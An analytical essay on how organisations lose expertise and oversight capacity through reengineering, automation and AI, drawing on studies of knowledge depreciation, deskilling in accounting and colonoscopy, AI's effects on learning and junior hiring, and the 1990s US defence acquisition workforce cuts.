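Reengineering's founders told companies to forget how they used to work. Keith Grint and Peter Case attacked this demand in an essay summarised by Thommesen (2000) in *The Reengineering Revolution*. They compared reengineered companies to the sailors in the Odyssey who ate the lotus and forgot everything else. They preferred the term "arranged amnesia", because the method required companies to forget their own past while it borrowed selectively from older management ideas. Thommesen adds that the later enthusiasm for "knowledge management", which aimed to preserve what employees know, can be read as a reaction to the damage.

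But some routines were worth losing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* distinguishes accidental forgetting, which usually destroys valuable knowledge, from intentional forgetting, which can rid a company of knowledge it should not keep. The invoice-matching skills of Ford's clerks are an example of such knowledge. David and Brachet make the same point in economic terms, arguing that losing people costs less when a new technology has made their skills obsolete.

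Old routines are also hard to judge from outside. According to Levitt and March (1988), an organisation becomes more likely to use a routine after meeting its targets with it, and less likely after failing. A puzzling extra check may therefore exist because somebody once paid a supplier twice, or it may equally be a habit that nobody has questioned since the reason for it disappeared. A design team needs someone who remembers which it is.

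Even a modest redesign makes some experience useless. In 1978 Lockheed began building a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage and two fewer doors, in the same plants as the original. Benkard estimates that only about 70 percent of the experience carried over, so the first plane of the new model took about 25 percent more labour than another plane of the old model would have. A company that redesigns a whole process should expect to lose more, and is betting that the new process will be good enough to make up for it.

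Intentional forgetting is therefore defensible only if the new process works, and a company that lays people off before it knows this has to guess which of their skills will become useless. Cutting jobs is also a clumsy way to get rid of bad routines, because the people who leave take useful knowledge with them too.

### From factories to offices

Reengineering mostly changed office work, and the evidence on forgetting in services varies widely. Darr, Argote and Epple's *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* used a year and a half of weekly data from 36 pizza restaurants in Pennsylvania. According to David and Brachet, the restaurants kept only about 5 percent of their experience from one year to the next, and one suggested cause was high staff turnover.

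The study closest to professional office work is at the other extreme. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* analysed seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm and found "virtually no depreciation of knowledge". The firm also learned faster as it gained experience.

| Work | Experience left after a year | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | 3 to 14 percent | Argote and colleagues |
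| Liberty ships, 2007 estimate | Much more, possibly all | Thompson |
| Airliners | 61 percent | Benkard |
| Ambulance runs | About 25 percent | David and Brachet |
| Pizza restaurants | About 5 percent | Darr and colleagues |
| Architectural engineering | Nearly all | *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* |

Organisations forget at such different rates that no single rate can describe them all. Benkard suggested that forgetting matters most where work is labour-intensive, individual workers do the learning, and turnover is high, although nobody had tested this. A call centre meets all three conditions. Architects probably stay longer, and they leave drawings and project files behind. David and Brachet expect good records to reduce the losses from both turnover and fading memory, since new employees can learn from them and existing ones can use them to refresh their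 memories.

Payroll and claims offices probably lose knowledge more slowly than the ambulance companies but faster than the architects. They keep files, but a file usually records what a clerk decided and not the phone calls that led to the decision. An office that keeps its experienced staff at work should lose knowledge slowly, as the architects did. If many of them leave at once, the ambulance companies are a better guide, and most of the loss will come from the departures. The architects' result comes from one firm and does not show what would have happened if a third of its architects had left.

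Most factory studies also measure the wrong thing for many offices. They count hours of labour per unit, while a payroll office's worst failures are wrong payments. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* comes closer because it measures quality, using 2,732 improvement projects at 295 suppliers to one car manufacturer. Forgetting affected 16 percent of the quality gains that suppliers had made through learning by doing, according to Cottrill Research's *"Organizational Forgetting" and Supply Chains*. These firms were operating normally, so the figure is probably low for a company that has just dismissed its most experienced people.

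A company can slow the loss. Benkard suggests that it may pay to keep workers who temporarily have too little to do or, if layoffs are unavoidable, to arrange in advance to rehire the same people. An office trying out a new system could, for example, pay a few former clerks a retainer for a year. The money would be wasted if the system worked, but otherwise the office could call back people who still knew the job, though they would have lost some speed.

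## How experts lose skill and fewer beginners gain it

Skill decay is the decline of a person's ability through lack of practice. It affects both a former clerk on a retainer and a clerk who stays to watch software do the old job, since neither practises. A company can therefore weaken its oversight capacity even if it keeps all its experts. Those experts will eventually retire, and if software has taken over the simple work on which beginners used to learn, the company may have nobody ready to succeed them.

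### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Much of the operator's remaining work is therefore rare, difficult cases that the engineers could not solve or did not foresee.

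Operators used to prepare for those cases by running the plant by hand every day, and automation removes that practice. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who have only monitored for years may no longer be experienced, and that the most reliable systems might need the most operator training because they offer the fewest chances to practise. She also noted that the first people to monitor an automated plant had learned the job by hand, and that nobody could expect their successors to have the same skill.

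The argument carries over easily to office work. Suppose a claims clerk handles 2,000 claims a year, 100 of them difficult, and software takes over the other 1,900. The clerk still sees all the difficult claims, but no longer sees the ordinary ones that taught her what a normal claim looks like. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites Bainbridge's paper among decades of earlier research on questions that now arise in overseeing AI.

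### An accounting firm that kept its accountants

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a firm that kept its staff and whose software worked. The firm, which the paper calls AccComp, had nearly 1,000 employees in Northern Europe and did accounting for other companies, including keeping track of fixed assets such as buildings, machines and cars.

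A company spreads the cost of a fixed asset over several years, but the rules for its accounts and its tax return may differ. For example, it might write off €10,000 of a €100,000 machine in its accounts in the first year, while the tax rules let it deduct €25,000. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference, carry it forward and adjust it every year. The law in AccComp's country gave little practical guidance on this, so accountants learned mainly by doing the work.

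In 2008 AccComp bought a program that did these calculations and produced reports laid out like the tax form. The program could explain its calculations, and AccComp made one accountant responsible for attending the supplier's training and passing it on. But the other accountants rarely opened the explanations. One often didn't pay attention during the internal training, and another answered the tax agency's questions by pasting in text the program suggested. The accountants stopped checking reports they were legally responsible for, and the reports were correct for seven years.

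In 2015 managers dropped the program so that the whole firm could use one central system, which had no functions for fixed assets. They did not realise how much the accountants relied on the old program. The accountant responsible for the training disliked the decision and soon left. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking about balance sheets that did not match. Nobody had recorded the depreciation differences, because the old program had done it automatically. One accountant said they "kind of didn't even know" somebody had to do this. AccComp called in the old program's supplier to trace and correct the errors.

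The accountants then worked out the method again from old client files, the program's manual and the tax rules. The firm made training compulsory and had them write their own instructions. By mid-2017, about two years after the decision, their skills were clearly improving.

The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people, which began after the program was gone. Nobody had tested the accountants' skills before or after, so the evidence of their decline depends on memory. Two of the accountants who struggled had joined at about the time the program arrived. They struggled partly because they had never learned the difficult parts of the job, which is a failure of training rather than skill decay.

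The firm could also have avoided the crisis by keeping the program. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports in *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* that the accounting manager still considered it highly beneficial and thought complacency had caught his team off guard. But even while the firm used the program, the accountants could not have noticed if it applied a tax rule wrongly, and dropping it only exposed this weakness. AccComp lost much of its oversight capacity even though most of its staff stayed in their jobs, whereas at Miramichi, Canada's payroll centre, many of the experienced advisors had never arrived.

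### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

In colonoscopy, unlike in the accounting case, skill has been measured before and after automation. An endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software analyses the video and marks possible growths. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

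Budzyń and colleagues (2025) used records from four Polish centres to compare colonoscopies done without AI software in the three months before it came into routine use and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the change (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent). This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

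Several critics doubt that the doctors lost skill, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) summarises their published objections. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. If the doctors had become worse, one would expect significant falls in the number of adenomas per examination and in the detection of advanced growths, but neither fell significantly. It is also unclear how the centres chose which patients to examine without AI. If they used the software for patients more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find.

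A later trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Polyps include adenomas and some other growths.

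| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. The researchers had expected the gain to last, but after the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from its own starting point once the analysis adjusted for differences between patients.

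The Norwegian trial was large enough to be informative about the experienced doctors. After the software was removed, their odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval. The trial is weaker evidence about the less experienced group, because three of the seven doctors performed only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

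Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study measured doctors who were still using the software on other patients, while theirs measured doctors after they had stopped using it. Skill might dip while doctors have the software and recover when they lose it. That would be more reassuring for a hospital whose software breaks down than for patients examined without it while their doctors still use it on others. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable help from the software, so they may never have come to rely on it.

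Both groups of doctors handed over much less work than the accountants did. The doctor still steers the camera, looks at the whole colon and decides what each mark means, whereas the accountants typed in a purchase price and sent off the report.

### Learning with AI at hand

AI's effect on learning is easier to isolate than its effect on skill decay, because researchers can randomly assign who gets AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that those with the assistant scored 17 percent lower on a later test without it. They also did not finish the work significantly faster. The lowest scores came from those who had delegated the work to the AI.

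The average effect of AI on learning varies across other trials. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several of them. In trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 participants, AI improved immediate results but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Fan and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT to some of 117 participants and found that it improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they learned. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that AI raised scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations among 211 participants.

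*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), almost certainly the paper on the Contractor and Reyes trial, reports that a single study session raised scores by about one standard deviation and that access to AI added roughly a quarter more. A smaller gain remained a week later. The paper also notes that participants given AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, so part of the first gain may not be learning.

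How people used the AI seems to explain much of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes's participants gained most when they asked the assistant to explain ideas, and lost their gains if they had used it to write text. In the trials by Liu and colleagues, the AI mainly harmed people who asked for solutions rather than hints. But people chose how to use the AI, and keen learners may both ask for more explanations and remember more.

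Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomised the design of an AI tool among nearly a thousand high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. Students whose version withheld solutions and prompted them to work the problem out did 127 percent better in practice and no worse in the exam. Both versions used the same model, so the harm came from letting students skip the work.

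Older technology gives some reason for optimism. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' skills. But a student using a calculator still decides what to calculate, while a chatbot can decide that too. All these trials also lasted hours, weeks or at most a school course, and most of them tested people who were not yet skilled, so they are better evidence of how beginners learn than of how experts lose skill.

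### Which skills a checker needs

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody needs it any more. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the example of changing gears by hand, which drivers of automatic cars don't need to do. Keeping up an obsolete skill takes time that a person could spend learning a useful one, such as testing what software produces.

This is right about many skills, but a company can look for exceptions by asking what its checkers have to do. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over from an AI system that has failed and detecting its errors. Taking over requires someone who can do the job. Detecting errors requires such a person only when there is no easier way to verify the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives formal mathematical proofs as an example of work that is easy to verify, and open-ended research as an example of work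 that needs expensive human review. Ford's receiving clerks had an easy check, which they could do without knowing anything about accounts payable.

Omissions in AccComp's tax reports were hard to catch because a report with a missing entry looks much like a complete one. The accountants could safely have lost their speed at depreciation arithmetic, but they needed to remember that the accounts had to include a depreciation difference, since only someone who expects that entry will notice that it is missing.

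People seem to lose this sort of knowledge first. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who flew with automation largely kept their manual skills. According to Margondai and colleagues' summary, the pilots got worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing a failure and deciding what to do next. If office work is similar, testing whether staff can still carry out the steps of a task will miss the loss that matters most for checking.

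People who check AI's work also need to recognize when they don't know the answer. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), a working paper on how AI changes the supply of experts, describes five experiments that Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran with 3,132 people. In one of them, people declined to answer 35 percent of the time without AI and 1 percent when its advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments that did not pay for accuracy, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it, but were much more confident. Because the researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was almost always wrong, the results show how people behave when the AI fails, not how often it misleads them in ordinary use.

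Better AI may make some of these skills unnecessary as well, but a company has delegated prematurely if it lets them disappear before it knows they are unnecessary.

### Fewer beginners

Beginners usually start with simple work under supervision. A new payroll advisor, for example, processes ordinary changes of address before handling pay for an employee who has temporarily filled a superior's job. Simple, well-documented work is also what AI does best, so an employer that adopts AI has less reason to hire beginners.

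Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen have tracked young American workers through the records of the payroll company ADP. Catrinescu reports from their 2026 update that, between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10 percent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap. Pay barely changed, which suggests that employers adjusted by hiring fewer people. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it.

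Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), however, found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official employment records, and could rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. The surveys date from late 2023 and 2024, when the tools were much weaker. Earnings and hours can also hold steady for existing workers while employers hire fewer beginners, which is the change the American study found.

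The European Central Bank blames a cooling economy for most of the weakness in youth employment, and says there is not yet enough evidence to attribute it to AI specifically. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that the role of language models "appears to be limited". In the United States, employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire a median of 5.6 percent more new graduates than the year before. But entry-level job postings there were 7.5 percent lower in May 2026 than a year earlier, while senior postings were 14.7 percent higher.

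The payroll figures are good evidence that employment of young people has declined in occupations exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the cause. The cause affects how long the decline will last, since hiring recovers after a recession. Whatever the cause, the decline reduces the future supply of experts while it lasts, because an employer that hired no trainees in 2025 will lack the experts they would have become.

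### How a hiring gap reaches the experts

The effect on experts is slow, and a simple calculation shows how slow. Suppose 4 percent of an industry's experts retire each year, and at first just enough beginners qualify to replace them. Then the number of people qualifying drops to a fraction p of what it was and stays there. After t years, the share of the original number of experts still at work is

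S(t) = p + (1 − p)e^(−0.04t)

The second term is the part of the workforce that nobody is replacing, and it shrinks as people retire.

| Newly qualified experts, compared with before | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 45% | 30% | 0% |
| Half | 84% | 72% | 65% | 50% |
| 81 percent | 94% | 90% | 87% | 81% |

With no replacements, the number of experts halves in about 17 years. If the 19 percent gap in the payroll data became permanent and each missing beginner meant one missing expert, the industry would lose only 6 percent of its experts in the first ten years (last row). A gap of that size is unlikely to cause a crisis soon, unless the work has grown or the remaining beginners learn less than their predecessors.

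The calculation starts when fewer people qualify, which may be long after employers stop hiring. If a beginner takes ten years to become an expert, people hired earlier will keep qualifying for ten years after hiring stops. An industry that hired no beginners for ten years would therefore still have its full number of experts at the end of that period, and employers might conclude that the pause had done no harm. Even if they resumed normal hiring immediately, the number of experts would fall to 67 percent of its original level over the next ten years, because nobody would qualify until the new recruits finished training. Making up half the shortage would take about 17 more years.

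Catrinescu's model adds what beginners do all day. It describes a firm where junior staff do the routine, documented work and senior staff do the work that requires judgement. Each year the number of senior staff, N, changes as follows:

dN/dt = 0.05 × N₀ × Π − 0.05 × N − 0.2 × (surplus)

N₀ is the number of senior staff in 2022, and 5 percent of senior staff retire each year. The surplus is the number of senior staff beyond what the firm needs, and the firm releases a fifth of that surplus each year. Π, the pipeline index, measures how much unaided practice juniors get on work that AI cannot do, compared with 2022. An index of 1 produces just enough new experts to match the original rate of retirement.

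In the model's main scenario, the index falls to 0.36 by 2035, although the firm still has almost as many juniors as in 2022. Nearly all the loss comes from juniors handing their work to AI. If they worked unaided, the index would stay at 0.98. If the model is right, counting young workers on a payroll misses most of the damage to the pipeline, because the count treats juniors who never work unaided the same as those who do.

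As AI takes over tasks, the firm needs fewer senior staff, but the pipeline that produces them shrinks faster. In the long run, the firm needs 74 percent as many senior staff as it had in 2022, and the pipeline can support only about 37 percent. The firm has fewer senior staff than it needs from 2032. It notices little at first, because the shortage leaves only 1.5 percent of the work, measured by value, undone in 2035, but that share rises to 9 percent by 2050. In a scenario where juniors hand everything to AI, the index drops to zero and about 26 percent of the work goes undone by 2050.

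These dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Catrinescu assumed the retirement rate, the skill that senior work requires and the speed at which AI takes over tasks, which nobody has measured for such a firm. The model also implies that firms would need 17 to 31 percent fewer senior staff by mid-2026, but payroll data show senior employment flat or rising. Catrinescu attributes the difference to growing demand and to firms holding on to staff.

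The main result depends on the assumption that people learn only from unaided practice. A junior who works with AI and has to answer for its mistakes may learn what a future expert needs to know about where it goes wrong. Catrinescu calls this the sharpest question the paper leaves open. The trials in which people learned well by asking AI for explanations suggest that the assumption is too strict, so the model may underestimate how many beginners become experts.

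### Keeping people in practice

The obvious remedy for skill decay is to have experts do some of the work unaided. Suppose an accountant handles 400 cases a year, each taking 15 minutes with software and two hours by hand. Doing one case in 20 by hand would take an extra 35 hours, about 2 percent of a working year. Comparing those answers with the software's, as in the parallel running that Phoenix never had, would also give the firm a check on the software for the same money.

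Nobody knows how much practice is enough. Catrinescu borrows an equation from Caosun and Aral (2026), who modelled a worker using AI:

dS/dt = κ[(1 − u) − S]

S is the worker's skill, with 1 as the most the person can reach, u is the share of work handed to AI, and κ sets how quickly skill changes. If u stays constant, skill settles at 1 − u. An accountant who does 5 percent of cases by hand would eventually keep only 5 percent of their maximum skill, so occasional practice would do little to preserve it. Caosun and Aral's numbers are illustrative, and real skills may last on much less practice. A firm can check whether its experts are keeping their skills by testing them every year without the software, which AccComp never did.

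Experts and their managers may also value practice differently. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, a manager who looks about three years ahead hands 26 percent of the work to AI, and the worker's skill settles at 0.75. A worker who looks ten years ahead would hand over 14 percent and keep a skill of 0.86.

Catrinescu proposes reserving some of the hard work for beginners. In the model, when juniors do a fifth of the tasks that AI cannot do, and do them without help, the pipeline index rises from 0.36 to 0.59. The number of senior staff then stays within 2 percent of what the firm needs until 2050. But juniors do these tasks worse, which lowers output by about 4 percent every year. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's output therefore has no reason to adopt the policy, which leaves the firm worse off than it would otherwise have been until some time after 2035, and better off by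 2050.

A cheaper version might be to let juniors attempt a task first, then show them the AI's answer and send the customer whichever is better. The chatbot that withheld solutions from high-school students worked on the same principle. This approach would help less with tasks where the AI's answer is unreliable, which are the tasks future experts most need to learn.

Beginners also need to see the consequences of their mistakes. If a senior employee approves an AI system's work, a complaint about a wrong payment goes to the senior employee, who learns from it, and the junior never hears of it. Beginners need teachers as well. Catrinescu notes that when a firm shrinks through voluntary departures, it tends to lose the people with the best prospects elsewhere, who are often the ones able to train others.

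Early evidence from medicine suggests that AI does not have to harm training. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better on quality measures when working independently. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so this is weak evidence.

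Some employers have noticed the problem. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering, compares organisations on eight dimensions, including how they maintain staff skills. IBM announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff, and shifted those jobs from coding towards work with customers. That will keep beginners in the company, but it will not by itself produce people who can check code.

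AccComp changed how its accountants learned after seeing the result of the old way. Its managers wanted to bring back some automation for repetitive work. They also told team leaders to stop answering every question, so that accountants would have to work out the answer among themselves before asking.

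## What happens when the people who check the work are cut

AccComp's accountants were responsible for checking their own reports. Larger organisations also employ auditors, inspectors and contract supervisors, whose main job is to check other people's work. These employees are at particular risk in a restructuring. They make nothing that customers buy, so accountants count them as overhead, and the errors they prevent do not appear in any report.

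Suppose a company pays ten inspectors a total of $1 million a year, and they catch 200 errors a year that would have cost $8,000 each, or $1.6 million in all. The accounts show the $1 million but not the $1.6 million. The company dismisses the inspectors, and a quarter of each year's uncaught errors come to light in each of the following four years. The company saves $1 million in the first year, $600,000 in the second and $200,000 in the third. From the fourth year on, the errors cost more than the inspectors would have, but the earlier savings cover the difference until the seventh year, when the manager who made the cut has probably moved on.

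In the 1990s the US government cut the staff who award and supervise its defence contracts, and auditors followed the results for decades.

### Reengineering the government

In March 1993 President Clinton announced the National Performance Review. Vice President Al Gore led the six-month study of how to make the federal government cheaper and more efficient. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Performance Review and Other Government Reform Initiatives*, one of its teams worked on "reengineering through information technology". That September the review made about 380 recommendations and projected savings of $108 billion.

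Much of the saving depended on job cuts. The White House (1993) assumed in its estimates that "agency reengineering" would allow 12 percent fewer civilian staff within five years, mainly among "administrative and central control staffs and supervisors". The cut was anticipatory because the White House set the percentage before the agencies had redesigned their work.

The review's planners thought many of these staff did more harm than good. *From Gore to DOGE* (Menchaca, 2025) quotes the review's director, Bob Stone, as saying that roughly one federal employee in three "had the job of interfering with" the other two. Stone wanted fewer inspectors general (the independent auditors inside agencies), controllers, procurement officers and personnel specialists. Hammer had made a similar case against checkers in companies.

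The planners had some reason for this view. In the decade after 1980, the executive branch grew by 7 percent and its procurement staff by 60 percent. Kelman (2017), who ran federal procurement policy under Clinton, recalls in *'Reinventing government,' 25 years later* a Defense Department colleague who waited four months for a $40 dictation machine. The rules Kelman had to deal with probably cost more than the errors they prevented.

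The plan was to simplify the rules and then cut the staff who enforced them, but Congress ordered the cuts faster than it simplified the rules. The review's deputy director later wrote that the "thoughtful" cuts did not happen as planned. Agencies relied on buyouts, early retirement and layoffs. Menchaca reports that between 1992 and 2000 the number of procurement specialists fell by 16 percent and their support staff by 59 percent. The share of federal workers under 35 fell from 26 percent to less than 17 percent. The Coalition for Effective Change's *A Study of the Long-Term Effects of Federal Workforce Reduction* (2013) adds that many of those who took the buyouts were front-line employees, although the review had aimed to cut middle managers.

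### Half the staff and more contracts

The defence acquisition workforce decides what to buy for the armed forces, chooses suppliers, inspects and tests what they deliver, audits their bills and closes the contracts. According to the DoD Inspector General's *DOD Acquisition Workforce Reduction Trends and Impacts* (2000), it shrank from 460,516 people in 1990 to 230,556 in 1999. Over the same period, the number of procurement actions, such as purchases, orders and contract changes, rose by about 12 percent, to 14.8 million. The number of actions worth more than $100,000, which take the most work, rose by 28 percent. In 1999 there were about two and a half times as many of these large actions per worker as in 1990.

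These figures overstate the loss of checkers, because Congress defined the workforce to include almost everyone at the acquisition organisations, even clerks and manual workers. Manual workers made up about a quarter of the reduction. The number of contracting officers, who award and administer contracts, fell by only 13 percent between 1994 and 1999.

Quality assurance and inspection lost 57 percent of its civilian staff, while white-collar staff as a whole fell by 45 percent and engineers by 34 percent. The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' costs, shrank by 44 percent.

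Congress ordered many of the cuts. A law for fiscal year 1996 required a plan to shrink the workforce by 25 percent in five years. Later laws ordered cuts of 25,000 positions in each of 1998 and 1999, but let the Secretary of Defense cut fewer if he certified that the full cuts would harm readiness and the management of programmes. For 1998 he could have cut as few as 10,000 positions, but he chose to cut 20,096.

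The Pentagon did not match these cuts to the skills it needed. Its only performance measure for acquisition staff was how fast it cut their number, and it claimed credit for a 13.8 percent reduction in 1999, when its goal was 11.1 percent.

### The warning in 2000

By then the Pentagon had introduced more than 40 reforms to help the smaller workforce cope, and some worked well. One let employees outside the procurement offices buy items costing up to $2,500 with a government credit card. At one organisation, this cut the average time for these purchases from 11 months to about six weeks. But the Inspector General's auditors, who visited 14 of the 21 acquisition organisations, concluded that "staffing reductions have clearly outpaced productivity increases".

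Nine of the 14 organisations said they had too few people to manage requirements, a job that included reviewing contractors' test plans and watching their tests. Four said they reviewed purchases less carefully or less promptly. Seven were paying contractors for technical work their own staff used to do, and one put the extra cost at $20,000 to $180,000 for each person-year. One organisation had cut its cost-saving workshops from ten or twelve a year to one, and estimated that it was missing $20 million to $50 million in annual savings.

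One organisation also reported that when it stopped inspecting every product, some of its contractors stopped too. A deputy under secretary objected that less government oversight should not cause contractors to inspect less. The auditors agreed, but said it was happening. If this was common, dismissing an inspector lets through more errors than that inspector would have caught, because the people under inspection also become less careful.

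Most of this evidence comes from interviews with senior officials, who had reason to want more staff, and the auditors did not verify their answers. One organisation supplied data showing that the time it took to award a contract rose by 67 days, or 63 percent, between 1993 and 1999. In a related audit of service contracts, the Inspector General found one contract that had gone six months without a contracting officer, and a technical monitor overseeing 43 contracts worth about $621 million.

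The Pentagon's own projections showed its acquisition workforce losing about 55,000 experienced civilians by 2005, or 43 percent of the total, while only 4 percent of its civilian staff were under 31. Nextgov's *Work force hinders procurement reform* reports that in March 2000 officials told Congress the reforms had delivered less than they should have, mostly because the workforce was shrinking and poorly trained. Procurement officers often did not know how to use the new methods.

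### Contracting for the war in Iraq

The Inspector General sent the audit to the office of Jacques Gansler, then the under secretary for acquisition. In 2007 the Secretary of the Army asked Gansler to lead a commission on what had gone wrong with Army contracting in Iraq, Afghanistan and Kuwait.

Contracting had grown a great deal between the two reports. Kelman writes that federal procurement spending more than doubled from 2001 to 2008, while the contracting workforce grew by only 8 percent. The Defense Contract Management Agency, which mostly supervises contracts after the government awards them, lost half its staff in the 1990s and about another fifth by 2008.

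The commission interviewed 122 people in 45 days. In his later testimony on its findings, *Urgent Reform Required*, Gansler (2010) said the Army's contracting staff had fallen from about 10,000 in 1990 to 5,500, while its workload had grown about sevenfold. Some 270,000 contractors were working in Iraq and Afghanistan. The staff had also lost authority because the number of contracting posts for generals and admirals fell from nine in the 1990s to one by 2007, leaving few senior officers to argue their case to commanders.

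The commission's work coincided with a series of fraud cases. By October 2007 the Army had 83 criminal investigations open into contract fraud in the three countries, and federal prosecutors had charged 23 government employees. *Gansler Commission Cites Systemic Problems in Army Contracting* (McMahon and Sheftick, 2007) reports that the cases affected contracts worth more than $6 billion. Gansler said many of the offenders oversaw contracts as a secondary duty and were not contracting officers. The Army had assigned people to oversee its contracts, but only 36 percent of those doing so in Iraq and Kuwait had the proper certification.

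### How much the cuts explain

The wars explain more of the overload than the cuts do. If the sevenfold increase in workload dates from 2001, keeping all 10,000 of the Army's contracting staff would still have left each of them with almost four times as much work as each member of the smaller staff had before the wars. McMahon and Sheftick give a lower estimate, an increase of more than 350 percent in twelve years, but even that would have overloaded the 1990 workforce.

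Differences among the armed services are some evidence that the cuts mattered. The Army reduced its acquisition workforce by 62 percent in the 1990s, the Air Force by 54 percent and the Navy by 44 percent. In 2010 the Air Force and Navy had filled all their posts in the contracting command for Iraq and Afghanistan, while the Army had filled only 80 percent of its commitment, which it had already reduced. But three services are a very small sample, and the Army had the largest role on the ground.

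The end of the Cold War was a good reason to employ fewer people. By the Inspector General's figures, defence spending on supplies and equipment fell by 26 percent between 1990 and 1999, but spending on services and construction rose by 43 percent. Kelman notes that service contracts generally take more effort to manage. An inspector can measure a delivered part against a drawing, but somebody has to watch guards or consultants at work to know whether they are doing the job.

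The workforce was already shrinking when the National Performance Review began, so the review cannot have started the cuts, but it gave Congress and the agencies a reason to believe that removing checkers was safe. Kelman, who had no part in the decision to cut staff, admits that he raised no objection at the time. He writes that in 1993 he did not think of procurement staff as important for managing contracts.

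Kelman still defends the reforms. When he took office, a technology contract worth about $1 million typically took 18 months to award. Credit cards and standing contracts, under which agencies could place orders without a new competition each time, greatly reduced such delays. He also thinks the reforms saved enough work in the 1990s that contract management did not get worse until spending rose after 2001. The complaints the auditors heard in 2000 suggest contract management had already suffered by then, although both Kelman and the officials they interviewed had a stake in the answer.

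Kelman concedes that the reforms did little to improve the quality and price of what the government bought. He argues that buying practices improved while management of the resulting contracts weakened. The best evidence for the value of the lost staff comes from the period when staffing partly recovered. After 2009 the Pentagon's costs for developing new weapons grew more slowly. Officials gave most of the credit to annual reviews of what each programme ought to cost, and Kelman writes that the additional staff made it possible to prepare these reviews and to negotiate for longer. Other things also changed in those years, including a fall in spending, so the additional staff may not fully explain the slower growth.

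### How long the repair took

Gansler told reporters, "It usually takes a crisis to make change. We have a crisis," according to Nextgov's *Panel finds contracting disarray* (2007). Congress acted quickly after that, but almost eight years had already passed since the warning.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 to 1999 | The Pentagon halves its acquisition workforce |
| February 2000 | The Inspector General warns that cuts have outpaced productivity |
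| October 2007 | The Gansler Commission reports |
| January 2008 | Congress creates a fund to recruit, train and keep acquisition staff |
| October 2008 | The Army sets up a separate contracting command |
| April 2010 | The Army describes a five-year plan to add 1,650 contracting positions |
| September 2016 | The defence acquisition workforce is about 24 percent larger than in 2008 |

*Federal Acquisitions* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Pentagon had committed more than $3.5 billion from the fund by September 2016. By 2015, seven career fields, including auditing, had exceeded their growth targets by about 11,300 people. Six others, including contracting and engineering, had fallen about 4,400 short. The fund had $875 million unspent at the start of the 2016 financial year, partly because of hiring freezes.

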